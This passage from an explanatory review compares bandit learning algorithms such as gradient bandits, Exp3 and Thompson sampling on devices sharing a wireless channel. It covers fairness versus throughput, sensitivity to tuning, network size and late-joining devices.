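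*Can Bandits Learn to Share a Channel?* (Szczech, Wojnar and colleagues, 2026) tested several algorithms, including a gradient bandit, on devices sharing a single channel. In each of 30,000 time slots, every device either transmits or waits. It receives 1 for a successful transmission, −1 for a collision and 0 for waiting. The gradient bandits all learned to transmit about equally often, and in large networks about 37% of slots carried a successful message, close to the theoretical maximum for equal random access. Exp3 did almost as well, but the devices' shares were slightly less equal. With one version of Thompson sampling, nearly every slot carried a successful message, but a single device often took over the channel.

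The gradient bandit is better only if fairness matters. In a symmetric equilibrium, the other devices leave the slot free half the time, so transmitting earns a device nothing on average and every device's expected reward is zero. If one device always transmits and the rest wait, that device earns 1 per slot and no other can gain by transmitting.

Equal sharing may also be temporary. With ten devices, a device that transmits slightly more than the others makes transmitting less rewarding for them, so differences should grow. Szczech and colleagues used a step size of 0.02 and a temperature of 9.9. If the temperature divides the preferences, as is usual, the effective learning rate is about 0.002. Small differences would then take about 49,000 slots to grow by a factor of 2.7, which is longer than the run. A higher learning rate or a longer run might end with one device controlling the channel.

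### Tuning, numbers and starting times

No study appears to compare gradient bandits, UCB and epsilon-greedy on shared channels, and existing rankings depend on the setup. In the access-point study, device satisfaction under sticky epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.5 was 31% lower than under the strongest-signal rule when devices resumed exploring after one bad period, and 27% higher when they waited for eight. With ε at 0.1 or 0.02, the waiting time made little difference if the devices were spread evenly.

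Performance also depends on the number of learners. In the 2017 Wi-Fi study, all four algorithms easily beat fixed settings with two or four networks, but with six or eight, Exp3 did worse than not learning. With five devices on the single channel, the other version of Thompson sampling filled about 92% of slots, but it fell below the gradient bandit as the network grew. Szczech and colleagues tuned every algorithm on networks of 5 and 20 devices, so the comparison gives little evidence of how an untuned learner would perform.

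Most of these experiments start all the learners together. The 2017 study also added a third network at round 2,500 and a fourth at round 5,000, and the networks adapted, though less easily as their number grew. However, the study shows this only for Thompson sampling, not for epsilon-greedy or UCB.
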